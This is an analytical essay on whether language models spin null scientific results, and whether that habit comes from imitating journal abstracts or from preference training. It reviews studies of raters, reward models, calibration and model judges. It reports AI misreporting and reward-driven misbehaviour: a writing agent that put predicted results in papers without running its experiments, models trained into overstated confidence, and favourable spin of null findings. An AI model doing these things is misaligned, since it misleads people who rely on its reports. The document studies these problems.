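| Psychiatry and psychology | 116 | 49% | 43% (40 of 92) | 71% (17 of 24) |
| Paediatric dentistry | 51 | 76% | 61% (17 of 28) | 96% (22 of 23) |

(The cardiology figures are approximate, because Khan and colleagues' breakdowns differ from one another by a few abstracts.)

Suppose a researcher gives a base model a neutral results section from a cardiology abstract and has it continue with the conclusion. A perfect imitator would spin about 29% of these conclusions (95% interval roughly 18% to 41%). A model that spun 48% would probably be adding spin of its own, even though 48% is the overall rate in the journals. That overall rate would be the right comparison if the researcher used the original results sections, including any spin. It is harder to set an expected rate for a bare table of figures, since journal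 authors rarely go straight from a table to a conclusion.

The severity of spin matters as well as its frequency. A model that perfectly imitated the cardiology abstracts would usually include some hedge or acknowledgement when it spun a result, and would write a highly spun conclusion only about 5% of the time. If a model spun 48% of its conclusions and half of those contained no hedge, its spin would be more severe than copying would produce, even though its overall rate would look like copying.

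The sampling method can produce a false mismatch between the model's rate of spin and the journals'. The benchmark assumes that the model picks its words with the probabilities it has learned, a temperature of 1. At temperature 0 it always picks the likeliest next fragment, so a model that had learned paediatric dentistry's 76% perfectly might spin almost every conclusion. The people counting spin also need to judge the model's text by the standard the reviewers applied to the journals. Khan and colleagues' two reviewers agreed well but not perfectly about abstract conclusions (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A stricter reader could count more spin in the model's conclusions even if the model spun results no more often than the journals did.

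### Text from outside the journals

Journal abstracts are only a small part of a model's pretraining data. University press offices write about the same trials for journalists and have an incentive to make them sound exciting. Statistics tutorials warn students that a non-significant difference doesn't show that two treatments are equally good. On technical forums, people often begin an answer with "I think" or "it might be". A large enough model can learn all these styles and use the one that fits the context, rather than averaging them into one level of optimism.

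The 48% benchmark therefore fits a base model continuing a cardiology abstract. It is much less informative about a chatbot explaining a trial to a patient, because the closest match in the chatbot's training text might be a health website or a press release. Someone would have to count the spin in those documents to find the corresponding benchmark. The same problem arises for research agents that write machine-learning papers. As van Hoesel notes, most research on spin concerns biomedicine, and much of it relies on reporting guidelines written for clinical trials.

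Papers that people quote and discuss more also take up more of the training text. It isn't clear whether this favours spin. Van Hoesel cites work suggesting that null studies lose fewer citations when their authors spin them. But in Khan and colleagues' cardiology sample, abstracts with more spin tended to have slightly fewer citations per year (a correlation of −0.20).

Models may also learn from text written by other models. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-generated text, that models wrote 21% of the 75,800 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Chauhan worries that when AI-written papers enter the training data for later models, null results and caveats will be among the first things to disappear. Chauhan draws an analogy with experiments in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lost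 the rarer parts of the original data, but does not measure this effect for scientific papers.

Such a loop would also make the two explanations harder to tell apart. If raters taught an earlier chatbot to spin null results and its summaries spread across the web, a new base model could learn the habit by imitation alone. Its spin would come from pretraining, even though the text it imitated got its tone from preference training. Base models trained before chatbots came into wide use in late 2022 avoid most of this problem, so they are a better test of what models learn from scientists' own writing.

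## Do raters and reward models prefer confident, upbeat summaries?

Preference training can teach a model to spin null results only if the raters or reward models that compare answers tend to pick the spun ones. Trehan and Chopra suspect that this training rewards agreeable, optimistic answers, while Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that raters mark down hedging. These are different preferences, and people often confuse both with a preference for certainty.

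The 61-versus-57 trial shows how the three preferences differ. A rater who likes certainty would favour either "the treatment definitely works" or "the treatment definitely doesn't work", though an interval from −7 to +11 supports neither. A rater who dislikes hedging would mark down both "the treatment may do nothing" and "the treatment may be a promising option". The latter is closer to the mild spin that was usual in the cardiology abstracts.

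Only a rater who likes good news would consistently prefer a summary that presents a null result as a success. Evidence that raters like confident text is therefore weak evidence that they teach models to write such summaries.

### Confident wording at different training stages

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, made an early attempt to trace overconfident wording to a stage of training. They gave nine tuned models 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and repeated each question with 49 prompts, most of which asked the model to indicate how certain it was. They counted strengtheners, such as "I'm sure", and weakeners, such as "perhaps". On average, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Answers with a strengthener were right more often than those with a weakener (53% against 32%, where guessing would give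 25%), but they were still wrong nearly half the time.

To find where this habit comes from, Zhou and colleagues gave the same prompts to models from earlier training stages. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, they compared davinci (base), text-davinci-002 (supervised fine-tuned) and text-davinci-003 (RLHF). The first two used more weakeners than strengtheners, while text-davinci-003 did the opposite. Meta's LLaMA-2 models showed a similar reversal between the base and chat versions. They concluded that RLHF introduces the preference for strengtheners.

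Davinci was not the base of the other two models. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of source code. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) gives the same lineage and cites OpenAI's index of its models. Any difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 could therefore come from pretraining. Code-davinci-002 would have been the right base model for this comparison.

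The main claim still holds despite this problem, because the reversal happens between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which does build on the earlier model. But raters also influenced text-davinci-002, because its supervised fine-tuning used human-written examples and model outputs that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. The model still used more weakeners, so either this kind of selection has a weaker effect than RLHF or OpenAI changed something else between the two releases.

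The LLaMA-2 comparison has a different weakness, because the chat model had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Its shift from the base model could have come from example answers, raters, or both. The smallest LLaMA-2 chat model also used more weakeners than strengtheners, so RLHF doesn't always produce the reversal.

A reward that favours strengtheners fits the evidence better than the possibility that preference training only sharpens a model, making its likelier outputs likelier still. Sharpening a model that leans towards weakeners should produce more weakeners. Zhou and colleagues also sampled at the maximum temperature, which counteracts sharpening, and strengtheners still outnumbered weakeners.

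These results favour post-training over imitation as the source of confident answers to quiz questions, but the tuned models still show signs of imitation. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted GPT-4o with equal numbers of certain and uncertain example answers in five languages. In English, 96% of its answers expressed moderate or strong certainty, but in Japanese 59% contained hedges, in line with how Japanese speakers usually talk. The model could have learned this convention from ordinary Japanese text or from Japanese-speaking raters who rewarded it, so the finding doesn't settle which training stage it came from.

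### What the reward model and the labels penalise

Zhou and colleagues then looked at what the training signal rewards. They gave a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about the capitals of various countries and had it score only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", without the name of a city. They also counted strengtheners and weakeners in the texts that annotators chose and rejected in four of the datasets used to train that reward model. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw similar openings and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

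| Wording | Average reward score | People relied on it | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's") | 4.03 | 86% | not reported | not reported |
| Strengthener ("I'm certain it's") | 0.82 | 89% | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Weakener ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") | −1.86 | 10% | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Neither the reward model nor the labels favored expressions of certainty. The reward model scored "I'm certain it's" well below a plain statement, and strengtheners were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones. Zhou and colleagues had expected the opposite. The reward model scored weakeners lowest, and in direct comparisons annotators preferred them 8% less often than strengtheners and 9% less often than plain text.

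A dislike of hedging can still make a model sound certain, even if the model never writes "definitely", because people read a plain statement as a confident one. The participants relied on answers phrased as "It's" almost as often as on those phrased as "I'm certain it's".

The reward model's scores also seem to overstate the annotators' preference. Developers usually train reward models so that a score gap of d means raters prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). The gap of 2.67 between strengtheners and weakeners would mean that raters prefer strengtheners about 94% of the time, far more than the slight lean in the labels. Some of this difference may be an artefact of scoring unfinished answers. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" looks like the start of a poor answer, and the reward model might have penalised the hedge less if the answer had ended with the correct city.

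Even a slight preference among raters could have a large effect after training. If raters prefer one wording 55% of the time, the implied reward gap is about 0.2. With a drift penalty β of 0.1, the reward tilt is e², or about 7.4, the same factor that raised the rate of spin from 20% to 65% in the earlier example. This calculation assumes idealised RLHF and a reward model that exactly reproduces the raters' preference.

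The annotators may not have disliked hedging at all. In the multiple-choice experiment, hedged answers were wrong more often, and the same is probably true of many hedged texts in the preference datasets. An annotator who picked the more accurate answer would therefore reject more hedged texts than unhedged ones. The counts of weakeners don't hold accuracy constant, so they can't distinguish a preference for accuracy from a dislike of hedged wording.

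Combining four datasets may also hide differences between them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a way to identify what a preference dataset rewards without choosing the features in advance. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's internal representation into features a person can interpret, and then find which features predict the choices. Across seven datasets, they found that preferences varied with the source. A 9% penalty for hedging could therefore be an average of a strong penalty in one dataset and none in another.

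Movva and colleagues also distinguish what raters prefer from what a dataset can measure. If a dataset contains almost no pairs in which one answer spins a null result and the other reports it neutrally, its labels provide little evidence of which one raters prefer. The reward model will still score both answers by extrapolating from what it learned about other kinds of text.

### Raters miss more errors in assertive answers

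Raters might also favour confident text because they notice fewer of its mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* with news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave five models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

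| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency with request: crowdworkers | Inconsistency with request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported factual errors 57% as often as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but only 9% as often in the authoritative ones. They missed these errors despite being told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The pattern was the same for inconsistency with the request. This error matters most for summaries, because the request contains the article and an inconsistent summary misrepresents it. A spun summary of a null trial would make the same kind of mistake.

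The researchers weren't neutral judges, since they had designed the experiment. Their 300 answers were also spread over five kinds of instruction (two others varied the complexity of the language), with about 60 for each, so the true error rates are uncertain. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for small samples to explain.

Raters may not penalise errors much even when they notice them. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and another score overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. A misleading summary could therefore still score well, because the rater probably won't spot the problem and might not penalise it heavily if they do.

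Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that raters prefer certainty. The form asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and people are likely to find a good answer persuasive. The hidden instructions also changed more than confidence. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of Cohere's Command model responded that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make regular gin. The authoritative version of Llama 2 described sloe gin as "classic, delicious, and versatile" before giving the ingredients. A rater who preferred the second answer might have liked its confidence, its cheerfulness or its relevance to the question.

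The quality scores fit the pattern in the preference labels. Authoritative answers scored only slightly higher than those written without a hidden instruction, and cautious ones scored worst, so raters seem to penalise uncertainty more than they reward certainty. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary because the two models came from different companies and were trained differently, and Cohere had also tuned Command on preference scores.

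### Cheerful tone and good news

The closest large-scale evidence on upbeat text comes from LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), LMArena used a language model to classify the tone of the answers and compared it with the votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive answers did so 59% of the time. Neutral answers beat negative ones 64% of the time.

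Better models might also write more cheerfully, so LMArena fitted a regression that controlled for which model wrote each answer, the answer's length and its formatting. Positive tone still helped and neutral tone still hurt, but answer length had by far the largest coefficient (0.238, against 0.029 for very positive tone). Adjusting for tone and emojis moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 down the leaderboard and Claude 3.7 up.

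The analysis is observational, and its examples show how tone gets mixed up with quality. The sample answer for negative tone concerns a riddle about a girl called Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The chatbot complains about how the user phrased the question, then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. Users could vote against that answer because it is wrong, regardless of its tone. Users may also like expressive answers as much as cheerful ones. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena (formerly LMArena) suspects that some of them were replies to users who had asked for a roast.

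A cheerful tone is different from good news. The classifier was instructed to rate only the chatbot's style and ignore whether the content was positive. "Great question! Sadly, the trial found no benefit" could count as positive, while a dry but spun conclusion from a journal could count as neutral. The separation wasn't perfect, though. The example of very negative tone is a flat statement that nobody ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, so a plain report that a treatment did not work might get a similar label. The votes therefore suggest that people like friendly answers, but they can't show whether people would prefer a spun summary to a neutral one with equally friendly wording.

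### How clinicians judge spun null results

Boutron and colleagues also randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract of a cancer trial with a non-significant primary outcome, as The ASCO Post reports in *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. Half read a version with spin and half read one without. The participants had published or worked on trials or reviewed French research grants, so they knew the subject far better than most people who rate chatbots.

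On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians who read abstracts with spin rated the treatment's likely benefit at 3.6, while those who read neutral versions rated it at 2.9. Yun and colleagues used this difference of 0.71 as the human baseline for their models. The spun abstracts also made readers more interested in the full article (5.1 against 4.3), but led them to rate the same trials as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1). All three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in ratings of the trial's importance was not.

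This makes it hard to predict which abstract the clinicians would have chosen in a preference comparison. Someone who wants an interesting, hopeful answer would pick the spun one, but someone who cares about rigour might pick the neutral one. Nobody asked the clinicians which abstract was better written or more useful, so the trial shows that spin changes beliefs, but not whether readers like it.

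Each clinician also saw only one version. A rater in preference training sees two answers side by side, and might notice the spin in one if a neutral summary mentions the non-significant result. But a crowdworker who doesn't know what a confidence interval is might notice only that one summary sounds more helpful. Experts may not penalise a null result as such, judging by how journals treated the TESS studies that were written up.

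### When a model does the rating

Some developers use a language model to choose between answers, which is cheaper than paying people, but the model could have its own preferences. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which one AI agent wrote papers and another reviewed them. The writing agent produced papers from the keywords of 100 real ICLR submissions. In comparisons between papers with the same keywords, the reviewing agent scored the AI-written paper higher 66% of the time and the human-written one higher 26% of the time, a preference that human reviewers did not share.

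The reviewing agent showed some competence on a separate set of 100 submissions, predicting acceptance correctly 73.7% of the time and giving scores that correlated at about 0.50 with those of human reviewers. Li and colleagues attribute its preference for AI-written papers to the papers' style. They report that it also kept giving low scores to human-written papers that discussed problems such as risk and fairness, even after several revisions. They cite earlier work in which model reviewers gave too much weight to limitations that a paper admitted. A judge with that bias would penalise a report for being candid about a null result.

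A discussion of fairness isn't a null result, however, and the simulation did not vary whether an experiment had worked. The AI-written papers also contained predicted results, because the writing agent saved time by not running its experiments. If the agent had learned from the literature to expect success, these results may have looked better than the real ones in the human papers. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, but better-looking results would produce the same preference without any bias towards AI style.

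Yun and colleagues found that spin raised models' estimates of a treatment's benefit far more than it raised clinicians' estimates. If a model judge prefers summaries of treatments it rates as more beneficial, its labels would favour spin more strongly than human labels do.

Model judges also make the source of the habit harder to trace. Suppose a judge learned from journals that good papers report successes, then rewarded another model for sounding like those papers. Comparing the second model's checkpoints (copies saved at different points in its training) would show the spin appearing during preference training, even though the judge's preference came from published text.

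### A rater study with null results

A direct test would ask raters to choose between summaries of the same null experiment, varying confidence and framing independently. For the 61-versus-57 trial, the six versions might end like this:

| | Neutral framing | Success framing |
|---|---|---|
| Weakener | "I think the results don't show that the treatment helps." | "I think the results are encouraging for the treatment." |
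| Plain | "The results don't show that the treatment helps." | "The results are encouraging for the treatment." |
| Strengthener | "I'm sure the results don't show that the treatment helps." | "I'm sure the results are encouraging for the treatment." |

The summaries should match in everything else, including length, formatting and friendliness. Before the main study, a separate group should rate how confident and how favourable each version sounds, because an instruction meant to change one quality can easily change several, as it did in Hosking and colleagues' sloe gin answers.

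Each rater would see two versions and answer the question that developers normally ask, which is simply which one is better. Half the raters would also see a table with the number of patients in each group, the difference, its interval and the p-value. The others would see only the summaries. The researchers could then estimate the three preferences together:

log odds of choosing A over B = c × (difference in strengtheners) + h × (difference in weakeners) + g × (difference in success framing)

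Each difference is 1 if only A has the feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise. A positive c indicates a preference for certainty, a negative h indicates a dislike of hedging, and a positive g indicates a preference for good news. The preference labels in *Relying on the Unreliable* suggest that h will be negative and c will be zero or slightly negative. They give no basis for predicting g.

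The data table would help explain a positive g. If raters favoured success framing only when they couldn't see the figures, it probably misled them. If they favoured it even when they could see the figures, they probably either liked good news for its own sake or didn't understand the figures, and a short comprehension question could distinguish these explanations. Raters may also favour success framing because it is familiar, since spun conclusions are common in journals.

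The study should include some trials in which the treatment clearly worked. A careful rater should prefer "encouraging" for those trials, where it is a fair description, and the neutral version for the null trials. Someone who just likes good news would choose the success framing in both cases. It would also be worth testing whether g is larger when the wording is confident, as Hosking and colleagues' results on missed errors suggest it might be.

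Detecting a preference of 55% over 50% with the usual 80% power takes about 800 independent comparisons. The study would need that many in each group of raters, and more in practice because the same raters and trials would appear repeatedly. That is modest for a preference dataset, and a 55% preference is large enough to matter if training amplifies it.

Reward models and model judges could score the same pairs. They should score complete summaries, unlike the OpenAssistant reward model, which scored only openings. If g were near zero for the human raters but large for a reward model trained on their choices, the reward model would have acquired its preference for good news by generalising from other kinds of text.

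## Does preference training damage calibration?

Preference training might make a model oversell null results by making it too sure of whatever it writes. Researchers can look for this by measuring calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Several groups have compared models before and after tuning, mostly on quiz questions, and their results disagree. Even clear damage to calibration would be limited evidence about success framing, because a model can be badly calibrated without favouring good news.

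### How researchers measure calibration

If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them will be right. The usual measure of departures from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

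Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers and gets 45 of those right (75%). It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%). Confidence and accuracy differ by 15 percentage points in the first group and match in the second. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

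The ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, or whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 69 answers right, so it could have had an ECE of zero by giving 69% confidence every time, but nobody would have known which answers to check. Many studies therefore also report the AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The ECE also depends on how researchers choose the bins, so comparisons within a study are safer than between studies.

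"Confidence" can mean at least three things, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026). Token probabilities are the numbers a model assigns to possible next pieces of text, such as 55% for "B" in a multiple-choice question. Stated confidence is the figure or phrase the model gives when asked how sure it is. Hedging is the doubt readers perceive in its wording, such as "perhaps". The three can differ. For example, a model could give "B" a probability of 55%, say it is 95% sure, and write the answer without hedging.

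Zhou and colleagues measured hedging by counting strengtheners and weakeners. Most comparisons of models before and after tuning instead use token probabilities, which someone reading a summary never sees.

### Early results on token probabilities

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. In a quick side experiment, a version trained with RLHF looked very poorly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations.

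A temperature of 2.5 flattens a model's probabilities, for example from 89% and 11% to 70% and 30%. Since the same setting worked on all three evaluations, RLHF seems to have mostly exaggerated the model's existing preferences. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also documented the effect of RLHF on calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as evidence of harm. Developers have mostly stopped publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine more recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

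Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tracked LLaMA-7B's calibration through supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and examples written by a GPT model did more harm than examples written by people. They suspect this is because the GPT-written examples were more alike. RLHF did not make calibration significantly worse, even after three passes through the data.

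This suggests that models lose calibration by imitating example answers, but the experiment was a weak test of whether RLHF also does damage. To save computing power, Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of extra parameters. They had already found that LoRA limited the harm from supervised fine-tuning, so it may have limited the harm from RLHF too. The preferences also came from GPT-4, not people. Still, the result is another reason not to attribute every difference between a base model and a finished chatbot to RLHF.

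The same caution applies to the report in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's token probabilities. The paper's main finding concerns stated confidence. Tian and colleagues asked five tuned models factual questions and compared the models' stated confidence with probabilities estimated from repeated samples.

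On trivia questions from TriviaQA, ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.140 for its sampled probabilities and 0.068 for its stated confidence. On science exam questions, asking for one guess and a confidence lowered the ECE only slightly, from 0.256 for the sampled probabilities to 0.234, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.065. However, Claude 1's single-guess confidence on the science questions was worse calibrated than its sampled probabilities, and GPT-4 still had an ECE of 0.350 on questions designed around common misconceptions.

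A tuned model can therefore have poorly calibrated token probabilities and still report its uncertainty fairly well when asked. Similarly, Yun and colleagues found that models discounted spin better when they had to look for it first. But Tian and colleagues did not compare stated confidence before and after RLHF, so it could have been even better calibrated before.

### Rewarding high stated confidence

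*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models that had only had supervised fine-tuning with versions of the same models that had also had preference training, one by RLHF and one by DPO. All four answered common-sense questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The preference-trained models' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, while the other two models' ratings were spread out. Because the comparison starts after supervised fine-tuning, it is much better evidence about preference training than a comparison with a base model.

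They then tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence. They took pairs of identical answers and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently rated the answer with the higher confidence score higher, even for answers that the original dataset had marked as worse.

This may reflect a penalty for expressing doubt more than a reward for expressing certainty, as with the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested. Leng and colleagues did not compare a high confidence score with no score.

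Leng and colleagues trained several versions of Llama 3 8B from the same fine-tuned model to see how this preference affects training. The table shows how well each version did on the common-sense questions when it answered without reasoning first.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Standard RLHF | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
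| RLHF with confidence requests, original reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| RLHF with confidence requests, corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| RLHF with confidence requests, corrected reward calculation | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

With direct answers, standard RLHF lowered Llama's expected calibration error on four of the six test sets, although Leng and colleagues write that it makes calibration worse. For their other model, Mistral 7B, the changes were under two points and were mostly increases.

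Stated confidence can rise while ECE falls if accuracy rises more. If the models were overconfident in every bin, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is about 92.6% before RLHF and 93.7% after it. Llama's confidence would then have risen by about one point, while its accuracy rose by more than four.

The third row is more revealing because the training prompts in standard RLHF didn't ask for confidence, so the reward model had few confidence scores to reward. For the third version, Leng and colleagues kept the original reward model but added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Accuracy and ECE then add up to 99.7%, and the AUC is close to 0.5, so the model was apparently claiming full confidence almost every time. It did the same on school maths problems, where only about 10% of its direct answers were right.

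With the same prompts and a corrected reward model, the error fell from 0.222 to 0.121. This is good evidence that a reward model's preferences can train a model to overstate its confidence. But the model learned to write a high number when asked to rate its confidence, which is different from learning to call a null result encouraging.

Leng and colleagues corrected the reward in two ways. One was to retrain the reward model so that it prefers high confidence on answers that the dataset marked as better and low confidence on answers marked as worse. The other keeps the original reward model and adjusts its scores:

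adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − recent average reward) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

The reward on the right-hand side is the answer's score without its confidence statement. If an answer scores one point above the recent average, claiming 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward and claiming 20% subtracts 0.6. If it scores one point below, claiming 90% subtracts 0.8 and claiming 20% adds 0.6. The model therefore earns the most reward by stating high confidence in its better answers and low confidence in its worse ones.

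Both corrections reduced calibration error with little change in accuracy or in scores on two general chat benchmarks. But neither raised the AUC above that of the model before RLHF, so in this test the corrections mostly brought the models' overall confidence closer to their accuracy, without making confidence a better guide to which answers were wrong.

Both methods also rely on preference judgments to decide which answers are good. If the reward model scored a spun summary of the 61-versus-57 trial above average, the adjusted reward would be higher when the model was confident in that summary.

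### Models trust their own answers more

More recent models show larger losses of calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured token probabilities on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but raised the expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the chat format that tuned models normally use added another 2.7 points.

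The size of the effect varied a lot between models. The ECE of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.057 to 0.109 with tuning and the chat format, while that of Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.062 to 0.421. Like others between base and finished models, this comparison can't show how much of the damage came from preference training.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points. A tendency to agree with the user would instead have raised confidence in answers placed in the user's turn.

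The researchers put each of the four options into the model's turn, one at a time, so the models had not chosen these answers themselves. In this position, average confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, although only one could be right. The wording of the request also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer" in at least one version, which might explain part of the difference.

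This could matter for research agents, which judge experiments they ran and wrote up themselves. An agent might be overconfident in its own claim that a method works, but it might be equally overconfident in a claim that the method failed, as one of Kirgis and colleagues' agents was. The study covers only questions with definite answers. It also tested the effect of ownership only on tuned models, so it does not show whether the bias comes from preference training.

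### Sharpening and reward tilt

Preference training can change a model's probabilities in two ways, which affect spin differently. Suppose a model will write either a spun conclusion or a neutral one. Let p₀ be the probability of the spun conclusion before preference training and p its probability afterwards.

Sharpening raises both probabilities to a power k and rescales them so that they add up to 1. The odds of spin therefore also go up to the power k:

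p / (1 − p) = (p₀ / (1 − p₀))^k

Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplication:

log-odds after = k × log-odds before

The earlier formula for the reward tilt follows from the goal of idealised RLHF. With Δr again the extra reward for the spun conclusion and β the strength of the drift penalty, training chooses p to maximise

p × Δr − β × [p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))]

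The part in square brackets measures the drift. At the best value of p, a small change in either direction no longer helps, so the derivative is zero:

Δr − β × [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))] = 0

Rearranging this gives the earlier formula, now in terms of log-odds:

log-odds after = log-odds before + Δr / β

With more than two possible outputs, the same reasoning makes each output's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β).

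Sharpening multiplies the log-odds, while a reward tilt adds to them. The table compares sharpening at k = 2.5, the inverse of Kadavath and colleagues' repair, to a tilt of Δr / β = 1.

| Spin before | After sharpening by 2.5 | After a reward tilt of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 40% |
| 40% | 27% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 60% | 73% | 80% |
| 80% | 97% | 92% |

If a model already spins 80% of the time, both sharpening and a tilt towards spin would make it spin more. If it spins less than half the time, sharpening makes spin rarer, but a tilt still makes it more common. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases in which the model usually writes the neutral conclusion before preference training.

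Real conclusions complicate this because each kind can be worded in many ways. Suppose the 40% of conclusions that are spun all use one stock sentence, while the 60% that are neutral are split evenly among 20 different sentences. The stock sentence is by far the most likely single output, so sharpening the distribution over whole sentences by 2.5 would raise spin from 40% to about 97%. A rise in spin from below 50% therefore does not prove a reward tilt unless the researchers have accounted for the variety of wordings.

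A reward can also produce what looks like sharpening. If raters prefer correct answers, and the model already gives them higher probabilities, the reward will tend to raise the probability of answers the model already favours. This may have happened to the model that Kadavath and colleagues repaired.

Multiple-choice tests are good at detecting this kind of change but poor at detecting a preference for good news, because no answer letter is more positive than another. A reward model could strongly favour spun summaries without affecting a model's calibration on MMLU at all. In Leng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the reward favoured high confidence scores, so the bias was easy to see.

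### Pessimism about biological hypotheses

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) found that two recent models were too pessimistic when tested on real experimental results. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, uses published data on how drugs affect gene activity, which genes cancer cells depend on, and which genetic variants are linked to particular traits. Each item gives a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cell. The model receives up to 16 related experimental results and estimates the probability that a direct test supported the hypothesis.

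Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could often tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones, with AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their probabilities were systematically too low. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the test supported the hypothesis, 0 if it did not). By this measure, the models did no better than answering 50% every time.

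Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but here the word describes the probability a model gives to a hypothesis, whereas in a quiz it describes the model's confidence in its own answer. A model that gives a hypothesis a 5% chance is very confident that the hypothesis is false. A model could therefore be overconfident in its own answers on MMLU and underconfident on EDB-Bio without contradiction. The direction of the error matters most for success framing, because a model that had learned to expect good news, whether from journals or from raters, should have given probabilities that were too high.

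Part of this pessimism may come from the benchmark's design. Igoe and colleagues balanced it so that half of the hypotheses were supported, although the original data were not. If most drugs do not affect most genes, a low starting estimate would be sensible outside the benchmark. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made them worse at separating supported hypotheses from unsupported ones.

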